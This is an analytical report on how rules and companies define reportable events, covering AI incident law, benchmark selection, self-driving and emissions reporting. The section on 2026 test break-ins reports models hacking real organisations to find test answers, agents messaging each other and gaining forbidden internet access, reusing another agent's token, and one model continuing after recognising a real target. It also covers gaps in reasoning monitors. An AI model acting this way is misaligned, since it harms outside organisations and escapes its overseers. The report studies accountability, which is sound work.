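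If a thief copied a model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, a signatory of the European code would have five days to report a serious breach, but in California the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The California law's phrase "single incident" also allows the splitting problem. If criminals used one model in ten attacks that each seriously injured ten people, the 100 injuries would exceed the law's threshold of 50 only if the attacks counted as one incident.

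To count, deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first condition has the same justification as an exemption for test traffic, since researchers provoke deception on purpose. It is narrower than the invented lab's version because it depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a model misled its monitors during a test of its programming skill, the exclusion would not seem to apply. However, the developer designs the evaluations and usually makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased. If it decides the risk has not, it sends the state no report to question.

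Members of the public can report an incident to the same office. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed, although individual reports are exempt from public records requests. From the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that a definition applies to that company. This annual review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

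SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it identifies critical safety incidents. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The company chooses the thresholds, so it could comply fully with a framework that flagged very little.

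The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own frontier AI law when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Other states have turned to auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's summary of laws enacted in 2026, reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it annually, and undergo an independent audit every year. If the auditor's main task is to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, she will be in the same position as the auditor with the March log.

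California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for organisations that audit AI. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a bill. Standards for auditors could make them more independent and improve their methods without settling what developers must log.

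### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord states that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

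The AI companies that signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. The pact leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law. What auditors look for also depends on the companies, since auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An outsider can sometimes tell that a model entered another company's network, but to know whether the access was unintended, she needs a record of what the developer meant the model to do, preferably one from before the event.

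*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

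An auditor working under ISAE 3000 has to determine that the criteria are suitable before she accepts the work, but a company could meet both deadlines by hiring her a month before its minimum standards exist. This might turn out well if she uses the month to challenge the drafts. But the company could also announce that it has an auditor before anyone outside knows what the audit will measure.

### Draft technical standards

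Technical standards are the most likely place for a detailed definition of an event. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Two drafts deal with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight.

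American and internet standards bodies are working on related documents. Zhao quotes the draft NIST AI 300-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as covering "only documentation of AI datasets and models", with whole systems left to future work. A developer could therefore document its model thoroughly under the draft without describing the approval step or the filter that determines what the model can do in a product.

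AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on how agents obtain permission to act, comes closer to defining an entry in a log. It lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao points out that these include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In Zhao's teaching case, an agent whose task involves one outside lawyer also sends a document to a press address. A log with only the minimum fields could record sending to the lawyer and sending to the press as the same action. OWASP, a software-security organisation, does ask developers to log such details in separate guidance.

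AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but this can't recover the recipient if nobody recorded it. The draft leaves the policy and compliance criteria to each organisation that deploys an agent. It creates no legal duty and may still gain fields. Zhao found the same limitation in the other drafts available in September 2026. They describe what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

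### The rules side by side

| Rule | Unit | What makes something count | Who fills in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | An "event", which the Act doesn't define | Relevance to risk, or to monitoring by the provider or customer | The provider, until standards give more detail |
| Article 12, biometric identification | Each use | Any use; for input data, a match | EU lawmakers |
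| EU AI Act, serious incidents | An incident or malfunction | Death or another of the listed harms | EU lawmakers; the provider judges vague terms |
| EU code of practice | An incident, though similar ones can share a report | The Act's harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The code; the signatory judges what is "similar" |
| California SB 53 | An incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception outside a test designed to elicit it | State lawmakers; the developer judges the test's purpose and the increase in risk |
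| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit | Status as a frontier developer | State lawmakers require the audit; the developer writes its safety framework |
| White House accord | A company's safety controls | Whether controls and systems work as intended | The companies |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | A dataset or model | A decision to document it | NIST, with whole systems left for later |
| AIMS (draft) | An action that an agent requests | Seven minimum fields, without the recipient | The IETF sets the fields; each deploying organisation sets the policy |

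## What have AI developers done when the definition was theirs?

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, and it was unclear whether several of these definitions applied. Nobody had died, and the break-ins happened during tests, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. The two companies therefore had considerable freedom to decide whether anything reportable had happened, how to count it and whom to tell. AI developers had used similar freedom in 2025 to decide which new models needed a safety report and which test scores to publish. Makers of self-driving cars in California had used it for a decade before that.

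### Break-ins during tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models had searched for the test's answers.

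OpenAI kept adding to this account. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during other tests. It had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. It also changed its description of the most capable model involved, from a "pre-release model" on 21 July to an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. The later description may simply be more accurate. It could also matter legally, because the AI Act has a separate exemption for scientific research, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it had the law in mind.

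OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

The "three" in that title depends on what is counted. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. That makes three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs, while counting each harmful run separately gives one in 23,500. In another of the six, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.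 One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Anthropic counted this as one incident too, but a count of affected computers would have been at least 15.

Anthropic published all these numbers, so readers can recount in whichever unit they prefer. But it gave no figure for runs in which a model reached the internet without breaking into anything, and it searched only its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI later found that some of its agents had gained forbidden internet access during training, which a search like Anthropic's would have missed.

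Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers want, though it concedes that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. The label matters to customers because a fault in the model, unlike one in the test set-up, could also affect their products. The evidence is mixed. One model stopped once it had worked out that its target was real, but another, Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which would have access to every transcript.

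On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed more incidents, this time at outside testers. In one, a model in a misconfigured environment at Irregular attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular had told OpenAI of related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. A count of faults might record one event where a count of attacked organisations would record several.

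The other incidents occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. AISI decided what counted as an event, and OpenAI reported AISI's count. One of the two OpenAI events covers several acts, including reusing an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed and registering accounts with outside companies. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't explicitly told them how they could use it. It classed these acts as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and weren't needed for the task.

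### The signs from May

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the longest account. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI didn't open a security incident until 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. Its staff fixed what they had found and resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was.

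For more than a month, OpenAI had observations of the behaviour but did not treat it as an event that required a company-wide response. OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, and has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run. Such weaknesses can keep an observation from being acted on even when nobody has a motive to hide it.

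OpenAI also left these tests out of its monitoring. Before the incident, it used software to check the written reasoning of many models during training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Like the invented lab's exemption for test traffic, OpenAI's lighter safeguards had a legitimate reason, which was to measure what the models could do without the usual ones. But this was safe only as long as the tests couldn't affect anyone outside. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

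### What voluntary disclosure is worth

Both companies could have argued that events inside a test weren't reportable, and both published anyway. The incident rules may not have required them to. In California, for instance, a break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage would probably count only if it involved the kind of deception that SB 53 describes.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence against gaming than OpenAI's. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so outsiders might never have learned of them if Anthropic had kept quiet. OpenAI could less easily stay silent, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it five days earlier. OpenAI also faced public pressure to say more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security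 and Emerging Technology, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. Still, OpenAI volunteered the signs its staff had missed in May, which Hugging Face could hardly have found in its own records.

A company that discloses voluntarily still controls what unit it counts, what period it searches and how severe an event must be before it gives details. Outside reviewers reduce that control somewhat. For example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on OpenAI's models on the same day as the company's.

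Even outsiders with no stake in the matter can choose a surprising label. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, classifies news about AI as "incidents", in which harm has occurred, or "hazards", in which it plausibly could. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. An AI-generated note dated 31 July in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed the case as a hazard on the grounds that there was no sign of realised harm, so a count of incidents alone would leave it out.

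### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Its AI Office had found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report.

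Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security requests included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. People quoted by Bloomberg said the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. So far the Commission has only confirmed that it is assessing the replies, and it hasn't found that either company broke the law.

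Lawyers dispute whether it could. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act's exemption for work before release plainly covers the summer's tests. The European Commission's public guide to the Act repeats that exemption. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. He thinks the Act's drafters never imagined the problem.

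An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing. But it can enforce the Act if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, similarly argued in MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world.

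The Commission's approach fits the purpose of the exemption, which was meant for tests that stay in the laboratory. But the same test would be exempt if the containment held and regulated if it failed, so a developer wouldn't know in advance whether it had to keep the records the Act requires. The Commission also suggested to MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and promised to assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty", and he thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover escaped models. Bloomberg's sources raised the possibility that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. The breach of duty would then have come before the escape, but pursuing it would take the regulator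 further into the activity that Scannell considers exempt.

Anthropic described only one of its three models as an internal research model. If either of the others was already on sale when Anthropic tested it, that would also make it harder for the company to rely on an exemption for work before release.

The answer will affect how many incidents regulators hear about. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise the Commission was concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

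### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety evaluations of significant new public models. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, and did not define "significant". Companies usually publish such a report as a *model card* or *system card*, which describes a model and the results of its safety tests.

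Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google had already run safety tests. But within days it had opened the experimental version to people using its free Gemini app, so the label reflected Google's plans for the model more than how widely it was available.

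Google published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and two months before it declared the model generally available. Under Doshi's explanation, Google could have waited longer, which counts against the idea that it meant to avoid reporting. Several experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its promises. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking international safety commitments it made in 2024. Google DeepMind said it was meeting them.

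OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, which did have a system card. OpenAI also launched a web page of safety test results in May.

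OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the 2023 commitments, under which a model weaker than the best available one needs no report. But this definition lets a company that already has a stronger model release a weaker one to millions of people without a report, even if it is much better than the product they were using. GPT-4.1, for example, was better at coding than GPT-4o, the general model OpenAI's customers already had. In both companies' cases, the label explains the missing document, but nobody has produced evidence that either company chose the label to avoid writing one.

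California's SB 53 has since removed some of this discretion. From January 2026, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by arguing that a rival's model is more capable. A small but capable model could still fall below the threshold. The law also doesn't count a release to outsiders as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer might therefore still avoid the requirement by calling a release "experimental", though it would struggle to justify this for a free app open to everybody. Practice has shifted too. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" in November 2025, it published the model card at launch.

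### Scores that nobody had to publish

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it promoted the model's first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, argues that a few large developers could test many private variants this way, choose the one with the best score and withdraw the rest.

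The study draws on about two million votes between 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models. That number isn't exact, since they identified private variants partly by asking the models who had made them, and models can be wrong about this.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a lab tests 27 identical variants, and chance moves each one's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. If the lab publishes only that one, readers see a real test result that misleads them about the model's quality. The lab has pre-filtered its scores by discarding the unflattering ones before the public count begins. Variants normally differ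 in quality, however, so some of the winner's lead would be real, and new votes after release would gradually reduce the part due to luck.

The study also found that large developers received more of the data from users' votes and questions. It estimates that training on even limited extra data can improve a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions. That figure doesn't measure how far any developer rose on the leaderboard.

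LMArena rejected much of this. Its co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. LMArena argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it wasn't unfair for some to submit more than others. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't check them. That is a reasonable objection to listing all 27 variants as if they were products, but it doesn't explain why LMArena couldn't publish the number of variants tested beside the winner's score, so that readers could allow for the selection.

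In a related but clearer case from the same month, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick that it had earned with an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download. Meta disclosed that it had used an experimental chat version, but not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and changed its policies. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta tuned the model deliberately, but its disclosure makes it harder to establish whether it meant to mislead anyone.

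### When does a driver's intervention count?

California's rules for testing self-driving cars, in force since 2014, required companies to report *disengagements* every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The companies had to judge when safety had required the driver to take over.

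Google's first report covered 424,331 autonomous miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements. Google said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. When a driver intervened, the company replayed the situation in a simulator to work out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Routine switches, such as a driver taking over at the end of a trip, can be left out for good reasons. But the public total depended on Google's own simulator, and another company could have chosen to count different events.

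Apple introduced a narrower definition within a single reporting year. Its report for 2018 implied a rate of about one disengagement every 1.1 miles, far worse than its competitors' rates. Apple explained that its drivers had been taking over cautiously, and that since July it had separately identified "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules. It counted 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,005 miles. Apple was open about the change, and its broader count had probably made its cars look worse than those of companies with narrower definitions.

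Comparisons between companies were therefore close to meaningless. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, compared with roughly one per 200 the year before. That put it ahead of Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project and reported one per 13,219. Readers couldn't tell how much of Baidu's improvement came from better software, easier routes or a narrower definition of a disengagement. Waymo and its competitor Cruise publicly criticised the measure.

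Tesla reported no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for 2020, although it had begun to give selected drivers a trial version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. Its lawyers told the department that the feature needed constant human supervision and so wasn't autonomous under the state's definition. This argument followed the wording of the rule, and it kept all miles driven with the feature out of the reports. The department initially accepted it, then told state legislators in early 2022 that it was reconsidering.

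The department eventually redrafted the rules. The version it published for comment in April 2025 replaces the disengagement report with reports of failures that prevent the automated system from continuing the driving task, and of other occurrences such as vehicles immobilised on the road. Outsiders can notice a stranded car much more easily than a test driver's reason for touching the wheel. The company will still have to use some judgement to decide whether the system "failed".

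### The cases by move

| Case | Move | Strength of the evidence | Is intent to hide shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counts six runs as three incidents | Bundling | Strong; Anthropic published both numbers | No, and the disclosure counts against it |
| OpenAI doesn't run its monitors on the hacking tests | None of the four; the monitoring boundary was too narrow | Strong; OpenAI's own account | No |
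| Escaped tests and the AI Act | Possible reclassification of use as testing | Weak; the law is unsettled | No; both companies disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | Reclassification | Strong that the label delayed the report | No |
| GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" | Reclassification | Strong that the label removed the report | No |
| Meta's 27 private variants | Pre-filtering of scores | Moderate; the count is an estimate and LMArena disputes the analysis | No; LMArena permitted private testing |
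| Llama 4 Maverick's special version | A staged performance | Strong; LMArena confirmed that it was customised | Tuning deliberate; intent to mislead not shown |
| Apple's "important" disengagements | Reclassification | Strong; Apple's own explanation | No |
| Tesla's unreported miles | Reclassification | Strong; Tesla's letters to the regulator | Deliberate legal position; intent to hide not shown |

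Reclassification is the most common kind of case in the table, partly because it is easy to document. A company that relies on a label usually has to defend it to a regulator or a reporter, but it can discard a result before publication without explaining anything. The three most informative outside discoveries came from Hugging Face's own security team, AISI's monitoring, and researchers with access to Chatbot Arena's votes. All three had records that the developer didn't control.

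## What happened when companies could choose which emissions were theirs?

Companies were reporting their greenhouse gas emissions long before AI labs began to report safety events, so researchers have had time to check some of the results. The most widely used rules are those of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose main part, the Corporate Standard, is still in its 2004 edition. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a non-profit organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members are companies, publish the Protocol together (Kasperzak, Kureljusic and colleagues, 2023, *Accounting for Carbon Emissions*). Under this system, each company chooses its criteria from a short list rather than writing its own.

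A company that follows the Protocol first sets its organisational boundary by deciding which plants, offices and subsidiaries belong to it. It then sorts emissions into three *scopes*. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls. WRI's *Operational Boundaries of GHG Emissions* gives fuel burned in the company's boilers and business travel in a company car as examples. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity the company buys. Scope 3 covers all its other indirect emissions, such as those from making the steel it buys. The Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but not scope 3, so a company that moves a tonne from scope 1 to scope 3 may not have to publish it.

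The menu offers three ways to set the organisational boundary:

- Under *equity share*, a company counts emissions from each operation in proportion to its ownership.
- Under *financial control*, it counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies for its own economic benefit, and otherwise none.
- Under *operational control*, it counts all the emissions of an operation if it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies there, and otherwise none.

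The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains that a company picks one of three approaches and applies it consistently. The company therefore can't choose the most flattering approach for each plant, but it can calculate its total under all three and choose the one that gives the lowest.

### One firm, three totals

Suppose a firm owns all of plant A. It also owns 40% of plant B, which it operates, and 60% of plant C, which it controls financially but doesn't operate.

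| Plant | Tonnes emitted | Equity share | Operational control | Financial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 800 | 480 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 2,300 | 1,680 | 1,500 | 1,800 |

All three totals are correct under the Protocol. If the firm switched from financial to operational control, its reported emissions would fall by 300 tonnes, or a sixth, without any change at the plants. Joint ownership causes the whole difference. A company that wholly owns all its operations has the same organisational boundary under every approach, as GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* notes.

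The firm's partners have the same choice, so some emissions can be counted twice and others not at all. Suppose one partner owns the rest of plant B and controls it financially, while another owns the rest of plant C and operates it. If the firm uses operational control and both partners use financial control, two companies count plant B's 500 tonnes in scope 1 and none counts plant C's 800. An auditor could check all three companies and find each report complete.

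According to Kasperzak and colleagues, the Protocol doesn't treat double counting as a problem if companies adequately disclose their approach. Emissions that a company's approach leaves out of scopes 1 and 2 should appear in scope 3. In an example in Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach*, a company without financial control of a joint venture reports none of the venture's emissions in scopes 1 and 2, but considers its share when it reports the emissions of its investments in scope 3. This helps readers only if the company reports scope 3.

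### Which boundary companies chose

Kasperzak and colleagues studied the approaches that 3,830 companies in 67 countries reported to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, for 2009 to 2019. By 2019, more than three quarters used operational control. The share using financial control had fallen by more than half, and equity share had almost disappeared. Of the 311 companies that answered every year, 45% changed their approach at least once and 11% more than once.

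Operational control usually leads to lower reported emissions than financial control. Over the same years, average reported emissions per company fell by a third, while a comparable average of national emissions rose by 3.7%. Kasperzak and colleagues suggest that the move to operational control may explain part of this gap, but they say this is speculation. Smaller companies joining the sample would also have lowered the average.

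The choice of approach has other explanations too. In 2019 more than 85% of American companies used operational control, compared with 31% of Japanese ones. National custom seems a more likely reason for that gap than American managers being so much keener to hide emissions. Companies may also find it easier to collect data from plants they run, whereas equity share can require information from many partners.

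Few researchers have measured how much the choice of boundary changes a company's total emissions. Smith (2016), in *Methodology options in greenhouse gas accounting practices at an organizational level*, gathered the few cases in which someone had, and interviewed organisations about why they chose their boundaries. In one case, a different boundary changed the scope 1 figure by 73%. We can't infer what is typical from one case, and a company with few joint ventures would see a much smaller change. But an investor who compares two companies' emissions without checking their boundaries could be badly misled.

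### Selling the plant

A company can also keep the same approach and sell the plant. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines what happened when American companies sold polluting plants. The study covers industrial pollution in general, but ownership determines who reports it in much the same way. According to the Gies College of Business (2025), where Xu teaches, the study used EPA data, which record pollution plant by plant, so the researchers could follow a plant after its sale. They couldn't have done this with company totals.

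Duchin and colleagues found that companies tended to sell polluting plants after environmental incidents, and that pollution did not decline after the sale. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure. Many already had supply-chain relationships or joint ventures with the sellers, so a seller could keep benefiting from a plant whose pollution it no longer had to count as its own. Sellers then emphasised their environmental policies in conference calls with investors. They also received better ratings for environmental and social performance and had lower compliance costs.

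These sales moved pollution outside the seller's boundary without ending it. Companies sell plants for many reasons, so Duchin and colleagues also looked at sales of plants that didn't pollute. They found most of the effects only for polluting plants, which suggests that environmental pressure contributed to the sales. They call their findings "consistent with greenwashing". That is a reasonable reading of the overall pattern, but the pattern can't establish why any particular company sold a plant.

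### Buying certificates

A company can lower its reported scope 2 emissions without selling anything. A *renewable energy certificate* represents one megawatt-hour of electricity generated from a renewable source, and a company can buy certificates separately from the electricity it uses. Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its "location-based" scope 2 emissions, which reflect the local grid, are 4,000 tonnes. If it buys 7,500 certificates from a distant wind farm, its "market-based" emissions are 1,000 tonnes. The company still draws the same power from the same grid. If the wind farm would have produced as much without the sale, the purchase hasn't reduced emissions anywhere.

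In a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Anders Bjørn and colleagues examined 115 companies whose climate goals had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership that checks such goals against climate science. The companies reported that their combined scope 2 emissions fell by about 31% between 2015 and 2019. Renewable energy certificates accounted for most of that fall, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The researchers estimated that the real fall was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that if accounting methods stayed the same, 42% of the scope 2 cuts that companies had promised would also not reduce actual emissions.

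These estimates assume that buying certificates rarely adds renewable capacity. Earlier research supports that assumption for ordinary certificates, but some purchases, such as a long contract that lets a developer finance a new wind farm, may well add capacity. A later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), separated potentially invalid certificates from valid ones. It found that under stricter rules, many companies would appear to have made less progress, while a small group that had switched to better certificates would appear to have made more. The current rules give those companies little credit for switching.

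### The energy used by one prompt

AI companies make similar choices when they report how much energy their products use. In August 2025, Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, a paper by Cooper Elsworth and colleagues. It estimated that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A narrower method, which counted only AI chips in active use, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The higher estimate also included the processors and memory that support those chips, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the data centre's cooling and power losses.

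Google published both figures and used the wider one as its headline, although it was 2.4 times the narrower one. A company that only wanted a small number would have used the narrower figure as its headline. The idle machines also belong in the count, because Google couldn't provide a reliable service without them.

Even the wider boundary excluded the energy for training the model, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's phone or computer. It covered only text, not prompts that produce images or video. The median also doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 99 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and the hundredth uses 50, the median is 0.2 but the mean is about 0.7. Google didn't publish the number of prompts, so outsiders couldn't calculate a total.

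Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who researches the energy use of computing, raised further objections in *The Verge*. They pointed out that Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt omitted the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, and that Google gave only a market-based figure for carbon, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would correspond to roughly 0.1 grams, excluding emissions from manufacturing the machines. The carbon objection is hard to dismiss, because the Protocol already calls for companies with access to such certificates to report both market-based and grid-based figures for scope 2 emissions.

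The paper also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Much of this probably came from better software and models, though a change in the kinds of prompts people send could also have lowered the median. Total energy use can rise even when energy per prompt falls. Google's data centres, which run all its services, used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

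### Temporary turbines

A dispute about xAI's power supply is over whether a machine counts as a source of pollution at all. In 2024, the company began running gas turbines without an air permit at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials thought turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed in the same place for less than 364 days. On this reading, they were temporary equipment, like a generator on a building site.

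People also disagreed about how many turbines were running. In spring 2025 the mayor of Memphis said only 15 of the 35 on the site were switched on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, obtained thermal images from an aircraft and counted 33 giving off heat. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines that July. The images provided a second record of turbine use, and making them didn't require xAI's cooperation.

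An operator could get around a time limit by splitting one long stay into shorter ones, swapping each machine for an identical one on day 363. Federal rules for portable engines address this by counting the time as one continuous period if the replacement does a similar job at the same location. In January 2026, the EPA also made clear in a rule on new gas turbines that operators of portable or temporary turbines are not exempt from air permits.

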